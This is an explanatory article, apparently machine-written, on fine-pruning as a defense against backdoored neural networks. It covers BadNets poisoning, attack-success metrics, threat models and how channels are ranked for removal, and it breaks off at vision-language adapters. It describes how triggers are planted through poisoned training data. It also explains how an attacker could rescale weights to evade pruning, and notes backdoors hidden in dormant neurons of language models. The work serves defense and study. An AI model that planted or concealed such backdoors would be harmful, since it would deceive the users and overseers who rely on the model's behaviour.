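# Fine-pruning: removing neurons dormant on clean inputs to defend against backdoors

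## Backdoored classifiers and what a defender can measure

Fine-pruning is a defense for neural networks that may carry a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern. The defender removes the neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, then briefly retrains the rest of the network on data she trusts. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) introduced the method in *Fine-Pruning* and tested it on networks that recognize faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses in *SoK* and found that fine-pruning is one of the three defenses researchers most often use as a baseline for comparison.

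### A stop sign with a sticky note

The best-known example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. They trained a network to find US traffic signs in photographs and sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To the training data they added copies of stop-sign images with a small yellow square pasted onto the sign, labeled "speed limit". The network classified 89.3% of unaltered signs correctly, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies. It also labeled 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

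The yellow square is the trigger, and an input without the trigger is a clean input. Attackers can choose many kinds of trigger. Gu and colleagues also used small pictures of a bomb and a flower, and other researchers have used a pair of sunglasses or a burst of noise in an audio clip. Adding triggered examples to the training data is called poisoning, and a classifier backdoored this way is called a BadNet. In the traffic-sign case, the attacker also changed the labels of the poisoned examples. Some later attacks leave the labels correct, which makes the poisoned examples harder to spot by eye.

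The poisoning ratio measures how much of the training data carries the trigger, but its denominator varies between papers. Abad and colleagues divide the number of triggered examples by the size of the whole training set, whereas Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, divide by the number of clean examples. If an attacker adds 100 triggered images to 1,000 clean ones, the ratio is 9.1% by the first definition and 10% by the second. That difference is small, but it becomes large when the attacker adds a triggered copy of every training image, which gives 50% or 100%.

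A targeted backdoor makes the classifier output a label the attacker chose in advance, such as "speed limit" for every stop sign with a note on it. An untargeted backdoor only has to make the classifier wrong. Gu and colleagues also built an untargeted one, by giving each triggered sign a random incorrect label.

### Scoring the attack and the defense

Clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that a backdoored classifier classifies correctly. For a targeted backdoor, the attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the attacker's chosen class. A defense should lower the attack success rate without lowering clean accuracy, so judging it requires both numbers. Many papers give only one. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of defense papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences give an attack success rate, but only about 48% and 39%, respectively,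 give clean accuracy.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defenses, adds a third measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered inputs that the classifier assigns to their true class. Attack success and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%. The total is lower when the defense keeps some triggered inputs out of the attacker's class but the classifier still assigns them to another wrong class.

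Untargeted backdoors have no chosen class to count, so Liu and colleagues use a separate formula for them:

attack success rate = 1 − (accuracy on triggered inputs / accuracy on clean inputs)

The measures can differ widely for the same classifier. Suppose that after some defense, a classifier labels 90 of 100 clean signs correctly. Of 100 stop signs with sticky notes, it labels 70 as stop signs, 5 as speed-limit signs and 25 as warning signs.

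| Measure | Calculation | Result | Needs triggered inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90 / 100 | 90% | No |
| Attack success rate, targeted at "speed limit" | 5 / 100 | 5% | Yes |
| Robust accuracy | 70 / 100 | 70% | Yes |
| Attack success rate, untargeted formula | 1 − (0.70 / 0.90) | 22% | Yes |

A 22% result on an untargeted attack is therefore not directly comparable with a 5% result on a targeted one. The untargeted formula has two other quirks that affect how to interpret the traffic-sign results.

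Even a network without a backdoor can have a nonzero attack success rate. In the untargeted experiment of Gu and colleagues, the BadNet correctly classified 86.4% of clean signs and 1.3% of signs with the yellow square trigger, so the attack success rate was 1 − (1.3 / 86.4), or 98.5%. The honestly trained network correctly classified 90.0% of clean signs and 82.0% of signs with the square. Its attack success rate was therefore 1 − (82.0 / 90.0), or 8.9%, because the square makes signs somewhat harder to classify. A defense that reduced the success rate of an untargeted attack to about 9% on this task would have done as well as honest training.

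Second, the formula makes a defense look more effective when it lowers clean accuracy. If accuracy on triggered signs stays at 60% while clean accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the computed attack success rate drops from 33% to 25%.

It is also good practice to compare a backdoored model with a clean one when measuring targeted attacks, since any classifier will sometimes put a triggered input into the attacker's class by mistake. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports both metrics for the backdoored model and a matching clean model on the same triggered test samples.

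### Layers, channels and pruning

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes the numbers produced by the layer before it, forms weighted sums, adds a constant called a bias to each sum, and passes the results through a fixed function. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the outputs of layer *i* are

aᵢ = φ(wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where wᵢ holds the weights, bᵢ the biases, and φ is the activation function. Training sets the weights and biases. The number of layers and their sizes are fixed beforehand.

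All the networks in the 2018 experiments use the ReLU (rectified linear unit) activation, which outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input through unchanged. This lets Liu and colleagues define "dormant" precisely. They call a neuron dormant on an input if its output is zero, and active if its output is greater than zero.

Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, in which many neurons share the same weights. A small block of weights, called a filter, slides across the input and produces one number at each position. These numbers form a grid called a channel, or feature map. A layer with 256 filters has 256 output channels, and each filter takes all the channels of the previous layer as input.

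*Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, includes a small worked example. The input has two channels, each a 3 × 3 grid, and a filter has one 2 × 2 block of weights for each channel. At the top-left position, the first block gives 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19 on the first channel, the second block gives 1×1 + 2×2 + 4×3 + 5×4 = 37 on the second, and the layer adds them to get 56. Sliding the filter over the remaining positions completes a 2 × 2 output channel with the values 56, 72, 104 and 120. Two more filters produce a second and third output channel.

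Pruning removes one of these channels. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (Li, Kadav and colleagues, 2016) explains that deleting a filter also deletes its output channel and the weights in the next layer that apply to that channel. In the textbook example, pruning one filter leaves two output channels, and every filter in the following layer shrinks from three blocks of weights to two. Liu and colleagues use "pruning a neuron" to mean removing one output channel.

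Deleting a channel that is zero at every position for some input doesn't change the network's answer to that input, because the next layer was only multiplying its weights by zeros. If the channel is close to zero, deleting it may change the answer a little. In practice, a defender averages each channel's output over many clean inputs, so "dormant" in this method means that the channel's output on clean data is zero, or close to zero on average.

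Engineers originally pruned networks to reduce the computation needed to run them. Li and colleagues pruned a standard image classifier, VGG-16, to cut its computation by up to 34%, then retrained it to recover close to its original accuracy. Fine-pruning also prunes a network and then retrains it, but does so to defend against backdoors.

### The 2018 threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker and defender know and can do. Liu and colleagues adopt one in which a user wants a neural network but lacks the computing power to train it. She sends her training data and a description of the architecture to an outside company, which returns a set of weights. She keeps a separate validation set that the company never sees, and deploys the network only if its accuracy on that set is high enough. The required accuracy might come from a service agreement or, as Gu and colleagues suggest,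 from the accuracy of a simpler model that she trains herself.

The attacker is the outside company. It may add any number of poisoned examples, alter the clean ones, change the training settings, or write individual weights by hand. But the weights it returns must fit the architecture the user specified, and the network must pass her accuracy check on held-out data. Earlier work on backdoors had often assumed weaker attackers, such as one with no access to the training data, which makes a successful attack more impressive. Liu and colleagues deliberately assumed a strong attacker because a defense needs to hold against one.

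The defender has the network's weights and some clean data, and she can run and modify the network. She has no triggered examples and does not know whether a backdoor exists. Comparing the weights with ideal ones will not help her, because training is approximate and even a company that trained the network honestly would not return ideal weights.

Anyone who downloads a trained model faces much the same uncertainty as a user who outsources training. Dunnett and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used weights from third parties. The user in the 2018 threat model supplied the training data, so she already has a large clean set. Someone who downloads a finished model may have to collect clean data from scratch, and someone whose training data came from an untrusted source cannot assume that any of it is clean. Abad and colleagues describe a trusted clean holdout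 set as a standard assumption in this literature. A defender should establish how much of this data is available, the clean-data budget, before she relies on a published result.

### What the defender cannot see

The defender can measure clean accuracy but not attack success, because that requires inputs with the trigger, which she does not have. She therefore has to make every later choice in fine-pruning, from how many channels to remove to how long to retrain, without knowing how it affects attack success.

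Clean accuracy is a poor test for backdoors. In experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that the error of their targeted BadNets on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, and in some cases slightly below it. They concluded that validation on clean images alone cannot detect the attack, which is designed to pass that check.

Per-class accuracy can give a faint signal of a backdoor. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that targeted backdoors reduce accuracy most on the attacker's chosen class, and the traffic-sign figures fit it. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 88.3% for the honestly trained network, but 82.9%, 76.3% and 84.7% for the BadNets with the square, bomb and flower triggers. But the comparison needs an honestly trained network for the same task, which is what the user was trying to buy. Without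 one, the user can't tell whether 83% accuracy on speed-limit signs reflects a backdoor or just that those signs are hard to classify.

Researchers plant the backdoor themselves, so they can plot attack success after each pruned channel and see where it collapses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the defender cannot locate that point because she does not know the backdoor. She has to use clean accuracy to decide when to stop pruning. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* does this in its own tests, stopping once clean accuracy has dropped by more than 5%. This rule limits the harm to the model but does not ensure that the backdoor is gone.

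Some published evaluations use information a defender would not have, and the effect can be large. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) examined how BackdoorBench evaluates ANP, another pruning defense. The benchmark chooses ANP's pruning threshold using attack success on the test set, which no real defender could measure. Xu and colleagues measured how much clean accuracy ANP removes from a model with no working backdoor, trained by the same recipe as the poisoned one. In the BadNets setting, the model lost 2.49 points with the benchmark's threshold and 6.44 points with a rule that does not use attack success. For WaNet, an attack that uses subtle image warping as its trigger, the loss rose from 1.78 to 6.79 points.

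Those figures concern ANP and do not apply to fine-pruning, but for any claim that a backdoor defense worked, it matters whether the person who chose the settings had access to the trigger. If they did, a defender in the 2018 threat model might not be able to achieve the reported trade-off between accuracy and backdoor removal.

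## Why triggers were thought to use idle neurons

A defender who cannot measure attack success needs some other reason to think that a particular channel serves the backdoor. Liu and colleagues reasoned in three steps:

1. A network that learns both its ordinary task and a backdoor must have had spare capacity.
2. The backdoor occupies that spare capacity, in neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs.
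3. Removing those neurons therefore removes the backdoor, at little cost in clean accuracy.

Dunnett and colleagues trace the idea that triggers use idle neurons to the BadNets work and say later pruning defenses build on it. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), which tests the pruning step on networks whose neurons communicate in discrete spikes, still gives the same rationale.

The first step of the argument doesn't establish the second. Spare capacity means only that the network as a whole can fit more than its task requires. Training could put the extra behavior in a few otherwise silent neurons, or spread it thinly over neurons that the ordinary task also uses. The claim about idle neurons therefore needs its own evidence, from measurements of neuron activity on clean and triggered inputs.

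### Spare capacity

Gu and colleagues asked whether an attacker could build a backdoor into a single network whose architecture the user had fixed. The obvious design would use several networks, which the attacker could not deliver under that constraint. In one of their attacks on handwritten digits, for example, they wanted each digit with the trigger to receive the label of the next digit up. One network could classify digits correctly, a second could give the shifted labels, and a third could detect the trigger and choose between the two answers. The user's network would have to do all three tasks.

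A small digit-recognition network learned a backdoor without losing accuracy on clean digits. It had only two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by two fully connected layers. After training on poisoned data, it misclassified 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for a network trained on clean data. It gave the attacker's label to 99.44% of digits containing the trigger.

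Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turned this intuition into a theorem for classifiers with two classes. They define a quantity called memorization capacity. It is the largest number *k* of separate sets of inputs, X₁ to Xₖ, that the learner could label in any way at all without making mistakes on clean data. For every choice of labels b₁ to bₖ, some classifier ĥ available to the learner must satisfy

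ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and Pr[ĥ(x) = h\*(x)] = 1 on clean inputs,

where h\* gives the true labels. If the capacity is at least one, counting only sets of triggered inputs that the attacker can produce, a successful attack exists. If it is zero, none does. The result assumes that the learner picks whichever classifier makes the fewest errors on its training data.

Two of their examples show why the theorem does not establish where the backdoor is. In the first, a linear classifier takes inputs with *d* dimensions, but clean inputs vary in only *s* of them, so the capacity is at least *d* − *s*. If clean inputs vary in 30 of 100 dimensions, for example, the capacity is at least 70. A trigger can push an input in a direction where clean inputs are always zero, which closely resembles activating a neuron that is idle on clean inputs.

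In the other example, inputs are numbers distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The true label switches at most *s* times along that interval, but the learner's classifier may switch up to *d* times. The capacity is then at least (*d* − *s*)/2, rounded down, because flipping the label at an isolated point and flipping it back uses two switches. Clean data cover the whole interval here, and the spare capacity consists of unused switches rather than any component that clean inputs leave idle. Memorization capacity depends on the data and the set of functions the learner can choose from, so it does not show which neurons of a trained network carry a backdoor.

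### The BadNets activations

Gu and colleagues first looked inside the digit classifier, where some filters in the first layer appeared to be dedicated to recognizing the trigger. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner. They took this as a sign that deeper layers would represent the trigger in only a few neurons. This was an easy case because the corner they had chosen was always dark in clean images.

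In the traffic-sign network, a Faster R-CNN object detector, Gu and colleagues found no dedicated trigger filters like those they had seen in the digit classifier. They suggested that this was partly because signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles. The network might instead detect triggers over several layers, starting from edges and patches of color.

Gu and colleagues did find a difference in conv5, the last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels. For the BadNet trained to give triggered signs random incorrect labels, they plotted the layer's average activations on clean images and on triggered images, and the difference between the two. The plots showed three distinct groups of neurons. The researchers report that these neurons are active if and only if the trigger is present, and that the trigger does not affect the others.

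Average activations support the idle-neuron claim only in a slightly weaker form. ReLU outputs cannot be negative, so an average of exactly zero means that a neuron output zero on every clean image. But a small positive average could come from a neuron that fires strongly on a few clean images. An unchanged average can also hide increases on some images and decreases on others.

Gu and colleagues tested whether the three groups of neurons mattered to the backdoor. They adapted the US traffic-sign BadNet to Swedish signs by keeping the convolutional layers and retraining the fully connected ones on clean Swedish images. The same neurons fired when the trigger was present. They also made versions in which they multiplied those neurons' input weights by a factor *k* before retraining. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula for untargeted attacks to their accuracy figures.

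| Factor *k* | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered signs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 74.9% | 61.6% | 18% |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 30% |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 34% |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 45% |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 48% |

The same formula gives about 3% for a Swedish network derived from an honestly trained US one. Strengthening the neurons made the attack stronger, which is better evidence of their role than a plot of activations alone.

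Because clean accuracy fell, at least some of the strengthened channels were probably responding to clean Swedish signs. A channel that stays at zero contributes nothing, however large its input weights are. These channels may have been weakly active all along, or the larger weights may have pushed silent channels above zero. Gu and colleagues amplified these neurons but did not remove them, so the experiment does not show whether the backdoor would survive without them. As a possible defense, they suggested only finding and inspecting parts of a network that never activate during validation.

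### The 2018 activation plots

Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement on networks for face and speech recognition before proposing to remove the neurons. The face network, DeepID, has three shared convolutional layers, and its trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses. They plotted the average activation of each neuron in the last of those layers for clean faces and for triggered faces. Some neurons that were dormant on clean faces became active on triggered ones. Dunnett and colleagues describe these neurons as a small subset of the layer's filters. Liu and colleagues call them "backdoor neurons" and report the same finding for speech.

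The pattern appeared in three networks, across images and audio and in both targeted and untargeted attacks, which is reasonable support for using it as a working assumption. But all three were convolutional networks with ReLU activations, and Liu and colleagues caution that their defense may not work for other designs, such as the recurrent networks then common in language processing.

The face plots compare clean and trigger-bearing inputs in one backdoored network. They do not show how an honestly trained network responds to the same sunglasses. Such a network might also have a neuron for dark glasses, and that neuron would look dormant if few clean photographs contained them.

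*UNIT* (2024) used Shap, a tool for estimating how much each part of a network contributes to an output, to select the 1% of neurons in the twelfth layer that mattered most on triggered inputs. It then compared their activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered inputs. The two sets of activations were indistinguishable in the clean model, but in the backdoored models they were much higher on triggered inputs. This suggests that the difference comes from the backdoor training and not merely from the appearance of the trigger. However, a neuron can fire much harder on triggered inputs without being silent on clean ones.

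Activations in a finished network don't show whether the backdoor neurons were idle before the attack. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, updates only neurons that at least one input activates, as Liu and colleagues note in discussing fine-tuning. A neuron that was silent on every training input, including those with the trigger, would therefore have received no updates. The backdoor neurons may have become specialized during training, and they may be "spare" only in the sense that the clean task doesn't need them. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that an attacker can deliberately make dormant neurons in current language models carry a backdoor, but this doesn't show that ordinary poisoning does the same.

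### What pruning for efficiency had shown

The claim that idle neurons can be removed with little loss of accuracy had stronger support, from research on pruning networks for efficiency. Liu and colleagues cite five earlier studies that found a network can lose a significant fraction of its neurons without losing accuracy, and say they found the same in their own experiments.

They do not cite a particularly close precedent, *Network Trimming* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2016). *Network Trimming* measured how often each neuron in VGG-16 output zero on 50,000 validation images, counting every position in a channel separately. The average share of zeros ranged from 31% to 52% in the first six convolutional layers and was 93% in the last convolutional layer. Across the network, 631 neurons were zero more than 90% of the time.

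Hu and colleagues then removed the neurons with the most zeros from the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer, retraining after each round. Six rounds cut the convolutional layer from 512 channels to 390 and the fully connected layer from 4,096 neurons to 1,513. The network had 2.59 times fewer parameters, yet its top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the five classes it scores highest, rose from 88.4% to 89.8%. But when they trimmed eight layers in one step, top-5 accuracy fell to 46.7% before retraining.

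Average activation is a convenient but imperfect guide to which neurons a network can lose, because a neuron that is mostly zero can still be useful. A good stop-sign detector, for example, would output zero almost everywhere in almost every photograph. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), which Liu and colleagues cite, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues considered it reasonable to assume that a channel with small activations detects something unimportant for the task. But they got better results with a different measure, which uses gradients to estimate how much removing a channel would change the network's training loss.

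This research supports only the part of the argument about clean accuracy. It measures a neuron's importance on ordinary data, so it can identify neurons that are unnecessary for the ordinary task, but not whether a backdoor depends on them. Finding many dormant channels is also not evidence of a backdoor, since networks trained without one have many too.

### Suppression and activation strength

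Liu and colleagues thought a backdoor could work without activating idle neurons, and suggested two ways this could happen. A trigger could suppress neurons that clean inputs activate. Or, because ReLU outputs have no upper limit, the network could encode the trigger in how strongly a shared neuron fires. They also built an attack that confined clean and triggered activity to the same neurons.

To see what this would mean for a defender, suppose a classifier computes a single score for each sign and outputs "speed limit" if the score is above 5 and "stop" otherwise. Without a backdoor, stop signs score 1 and speed-limit signs score 6. The table shows three ways to add a backdoor, each through one channel.

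| Effect of the trigger | Channel on a clean stop sign | Channel on a clean speed-limit sign | Channel on a stop sign with the trigger | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activates an idle channel | 0 | 0 | 8 | Ordinary score + channel |
| Strengthens a shared channel | 1 | 6 | 10 | Channel |
| Suppresses an active channel | 6 | 0 | 0 | 8 − channel |

All three classifiers label clean signs correctly and label the triggered stop sign "speed limit". Deleting the idle channel lowers the triggered sign's score from 9 to 1, which removes the backdoor without affecting clean signs. Deleting the shared channel sets every score to 0, which also stops the attack but makes the classifier useless, because it now labels every sign "stop". Deleting the suppressed channel sets every score to 8, so the classifier labels every stop sign "speed limit", with or without a trigger.

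With equal numbers of clean stop and speed-limit signs, the average activation is 0 for the idle channel, 3.5 for the shared channel and 3 for the suppressed channel. A defender who removes the least active channels first would start with the idle channel and might never reach the other two.

Later defenses focus on how strongly neurons activate. *MM-BD* (2022) reports that backdoor attacks cause abnormally large activations in a subset of neurons in each layer. To repair a model, it caps every neuron's output, using a small set of clean samples to find caps that preserve clean accuracy. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) also caps activations, but chooses the caps to keep the classifier from favoring one class by too wide a margin.

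Large activations fit the idle-neuron account, since a neuron that jumps from 0 to 10 is both dormant on clean inputs and unusually active on triggered ones. But a cap on activations can also restrain a neuron that clean inputs use, without removing it. This matters if clean and backdoor neurons are not clearly separate. Dunnett and colleagues cite later measurements in which most filters reacted at least slightly to the trigger and did not form two distinct clusters.

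## Ranking the channels and deciding when to stop pruning

In the pruning defense, the defender ranks the channels of a layer by how active they are on clean inputs, then removes them one at a time, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy has fallen by a preset amount. She does not need to identify the backdoor neurons. Liu and colleagues point out that this takes little compute, because she only has to run the network, not train it.

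### The procedure

Suppose the layer has *C* channels, each a grid of *H* × *W* positions, and let a(c, x, p) be the output of channel *c* at position *p* for input *x*. The defender takes these steps:

1. Split the clean, labeled data into a ranking set *R* and a stopping set *V*.
2. Measure the clean accuracy A(0) of the unpruned network on *V*, and choose the largest acceptable drop, τ.
3. Run every input in *R* through the network and compute each channel's mean activation, m(c) = [sum of a(c, x, p) over all inputs in *R* and all positions] / (|R| × H × W).
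4. Sort the channels in increasing order of m(c).
5. Remove the next channel in that order and measure the clean accuracy A(k) on *V*, where *k* is the number of channels removed so far.
6. If A(0) − A(k) is at most τ, go back to step 5. Otherwise, put the last channel back and stop.

This version differs from the original in two details. Liu and colleagues use one validation set both to rank the channels and to decide when to stop, while Dunnett and colleagues describe the method with a separate set for stopping. In their 2018 paper, Liu and colleagues also stop pruning once accuracy falls below the threshold, but they don't specify whether to restore the last channel removed. Restoring it keeps the network within the limit.

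The defender needs to rank the channels only once if she prunes a single layer. These channels all take their input from the previous layer, so removing one does not change the output of the others. She can also store the layer's outputs for *V* and rerun only the later layers after each removal.

### What the defender removes, and in what order

Liu and colleagues observed that pruning goes through roughly three phases:

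- **Unused channels.** Neither clean nor triggered inputs activate these, so removing them changes neither clean accuracy nor attack success.
- **Trigger-only channels.** Triggered inputs activate these and clean inputs do not. Attack success falls while clean accuracy holds.
- **Clean channels.** Clean inputs rely on these, so clean accuracy starts to fall and the defender stops.

Clean accuracy stays flat while the defender removes the unused and trigger-only channels, so a drop is her only sign that she has started removing channels the ordinary task needs. The accuracy limit caps the damage to the network, and because she prunes until she reaches it, she has probably removed any trigger-only channels by the time she stops. This works only if the channels the backdoor needs are less active on clean inputs than those the ordinary task needs.

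In the 2018 experiments, attack success did not fall sharply until 68% to 82% of the layer's channels had been pruned. In a layer with 256 channels, that would be about 174 to 210 channels.

### An eight-channel example

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier's last convolutional layer has eight channels, A to H. The classifier's clean accuracy is 95%, and the defender accepts a drop of at most 4 points, so accuracy must stay at or above 91%.

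| Channels removed | Latest channel removed | Its mean activation on clean inputs | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate (**hidden from the defender**) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – | 95.0% | 99% |
| 1 | F | 0.00 | 95.0% | 99% |
| 2 | B | 0.01 | 95.0% | 99% |
| 3 | G | 0.03 | 94.9% | 58% |
| 4 | D | 0.05 | 94.8% | 3% |
| 5 | A | 0.40 | 93.6% | 3% |
| 6 | H | 0.90 | 91.7% | 3% |
| 7 | C | 1.60 | 72.0% | 5% |
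| Not tested | E | 2.30 | – | – |

Removing channel C lowers accuracy far below 91%, so the defender puts the channel back and stops pruning. The final network has two channels, 91.7% clean accuracy and a 3% attack success rate.

The hidden column shows that she could have stopped after channel D. Removing A and H reduced accuracy by another 3.1 points and had no effect on the backdoor. A 1-point limit would have been ideal, since she would have kept A and H and ended with 94.8% accuracy. But with a limit of 0.1 points, she would have put D back, and the attack would still have worked on 58% of triggered inputs.

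She can't determine which limit is best from the columns she can see. A different backdoor that relied on channel C could produce the same columns, and attack success would still be 99% when she stopped pruning.

### Which layer to prune

Liu and colleagues prune only the last convolutional layer, which is the third in the face network and the fifth in the speech and traffic-sign networks. They reason that later layers encode the features from earlier layers sparsely, so pruning there has a larger effect on the network's behavior. Gu and colleagues found trigger-specific neurons in the last convolutional layer, and Hu and colleagues found that its outputs were mostly zero.

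Ranking channels is also simpler within a single layer, because typical activations can differ greatly between layers. A mean of 0.1 might be low in one layer and ordinary in another. Researchers who prune several layers often rank the channels within each layer and remove the same share from each. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) tests its backdoor attack on image encoders against a version of fine-pruning that removes 20% of the channels from each selected convolutional layer in the later part of the network. Xu and colleagues measure activations on 20 batches of clean images, then remove between 10% and 40% of the channels from every convolutional layer that has at least 64 output channels.

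Xu and colleagues also compared the two approaches on ResNet-18, an image classifier, with a BadNets backdoor. They removed 30% of the channels and then fine-tuned. Each row below is an average over three models that the attacker trained for different lengths of time.

| Attacker's training | Layers pruned | Attack success rate afterward | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs | Last convolutional layer | 2.0% | 1.49 points |
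| 100 epochs | All eligible layers | 1.6% | 7.11 points |
| 40 epochs | Last convolutional layer | 11.9% | 2.00 points |
| 40 epochs | All eligible layers | 2.0% | 7.87 points |

Pruning every eligible layer was more reliable but reduced accuracy much more. On another set of models, trained with a higher learning rate, pruning only the last layer never brought attack success down to 5% in 88 attempts, even with 95% of the channels removed. Pruning 30% of every eligible layer succeeded on all eight of those models and lowered accuracy by an average of 2.08 points. These results cover one attack and one architecture, but they are a good reason not to assume that pruning the last layer is enough.

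The last convolutional layer can also be the wrong place to prune in a residual network such as ResNet-18. These networks have shortcuts that carry earlier features around a block of layers and add them to the block's output. Xu and colleagues first pruned the final convolution inside the last block, but this changed almost nothing because the shortcut bypassed it. They fixed the problem by ranking and removing channels after the addition, where they feed into the classifier.

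Their first version had another fault that is easy to repeat. In many networks, a batch-normalization step after each convolution rescales the channel and adds a learned constant:

output = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

Here *z* is the convolution's output, μ and σ are the channel's stored mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned in training. Setting *z* to zero leaves β − γμ/σ, which is usually not zero. Xu and colleagues found that their pruned channels still had a mean output of 0.331. Once they also set γ and β to zero, all 153 pruned channels output zero. *Poison-then-Hide* sets the convolution's weights and biases to zero and also multiplies the channel's output by zero, but this makes the channel output zero only if the multiplication comes after the normalization. A defender can run clean inputs through the pruned network and check that the next layer receives zeros from every pruned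 channel.

### How to measure activity

The original method ranks channels by mean activation, while *Poison-then-Hide* uses mean absolute activation. The two are identical after a ReLU, because no output is negative. They can differ if the network uses another activation function or if the defender records the convolution's output before the ReLU.

The plain mean and the mean absolute activation can both mislead if the defender records values before the ReLU. If a channel's value there is +5 on half of all clean inputs and −5 on the other half, its plain mean is 0, so it looks dormant even though it is active on half the inputs. If another channel is always −3, its mean absolute activation is 3, so it looks active even though the ReLU sets every value to zero. Measuring after the activation function avoids both errors in a ReLU network. For activation functions that can produce negative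 outputs, the mean absolute activation is the safer choice.

The survey *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) also describes measures used in pruning for efficiency, including the average magnitude of a channel's outputs and the percentage of them that are zero, which comes from *Network Trimming*. These two can rank the same channels in opposite orders. A channel that outputs 20 at 1% of positions and zero elsewhere has a mean of 0.2 and 99% zeros. A channel that outputs 0.1 everywhere has a mean of 0.1 and no zeros. The defender would remove the constant channel first if she ranked by the mean, but the other channel first if she ranked by zeros.

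Ranking by mean activation suits a backdoor channel that is faintly active on most clean inputs, since counting zeros would make that channel look busy. But the mean depends on the channel's scale. In a ReLU network, anyone who can edit the weights can multiply a channel's incoming weights and bias by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100. This makes the channel's mean activation 100 times higher without changing the network's outputs. The attacker in the 2018 threat model may write weights by hand, so he could move a faintly active backdoor channel up the ranking this way. Rescaling would not help if the channel were exactly zero on clean inputs, because its mean would stay at zero.

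### Rare clean features

A channel that detects something unusual but legitimate can look just like a backdoor channel. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might have a channel for snow-covered signs, which appear in 1 of every 200 clean images. If the channel averages 12 on those images and 0 on all others, its mean activation is 0.06. In the eight-channel example above, it would rank just after the two backdoor channels, and the defender would remove it.

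The accuracy check would probably not stop her, because overall accuracy would fall by at most half a point even if the network then misclassified every snow-covered sign. Similarly, if warning signs made up 3% of the stopping set, the network could misclassify the entire class and still stay within a 4-point limit on the accuracy drop. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would reveal this failure and requires no extra data, although it might not reveal errors on snow-covered signs scattered across several classes.

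The feature may also be missing from the defender's data. If it occurs in 1 of every 1,000 inputs, a random sample of 1,000 contains no example of it 37% of the time. A channel that responds only to that feature would then have a mean activation of zero.

The main argument for separate ranking and stopping sets is that removing a channel that is zero on every ranking image cannot change accuracy on those images, even if the channel matters on others. A separate stopping set may include the rare images that activate it. Dunnett and colleagues note that a validation set has the drawback of using up clean data, which the defender may have little of.

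A small stopping set also gives only a coarse measure of accuracy. With 100 images, each mistake lowers accuracy by one point, so five more mistakes than before pruning would exceed a 4-point limit. The defender might stop pruning because of a few borderline images.

### How large a drop to accept

Liu and colleagues stop pruning when accuracy has fallen by more than 4%, slightly stricter than the 5% rule mentioned earlier. The right limit depends on the network and its use, and neither figure comes from a theory of how much accuracy to give up to remove a backdoor.

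A generous pruning limit makes the defender more likely to remove all the trigger-only channels, and fine-tuning may later recover some of the lost accuracy. A strict limit protects rare features and leaves less to repair. The defender can measure most of the damage from pruning too much, but she has no way to tell if the backdoor has survived because she pruned too little.

Both threshold rules for ANP described earlier allow a loss of up to 10% of the original accuracy, but one ignores attack success and prunes as much as that limit permits. Xu and colleagues found that, for each of nine attacks, the two rules removed the backdoor in the same number of runs. The thresholds were the same in 97 of the 110 runs on poisoned models. In these tests, ignoring attack success led to a greater loss of clean accuracy but did not make removal less likely.

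That limit was generous. In their own experiments, Xu and colleagues allowed ANP to lose only two points. It removed the backdoor from 3 of 14 models, and the average attack success rate was still 51%. Those models were also trained differently, so the stricter limit may not fully explain the result.

Some researchers skip the accuracy check and prune a fixed share of the channels. This is quick and easy to reproduce, but the right share varies. In the 2018 networks, pruning 20% of the last convolutional layer would have removed only unused channels. When Xu and colleagues pruned all eligible layers and then fine-tuned, removing 10% of the channels cleared the backdoor from three of eight models, and removing 20% cleared it from all eight. Pruning 40% instead of 20% increased the average loss of accuracy from 1.12 to 3.43 percentage points.

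### Adapting the rule to a vision-language model

Researchers now also apply fine-pruning to models that take in images and produce text. These models often have an image encoder, a language model, and a small adapter that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. A company may train only the adapter for a new task, which gives an attacker a chance to poison it.

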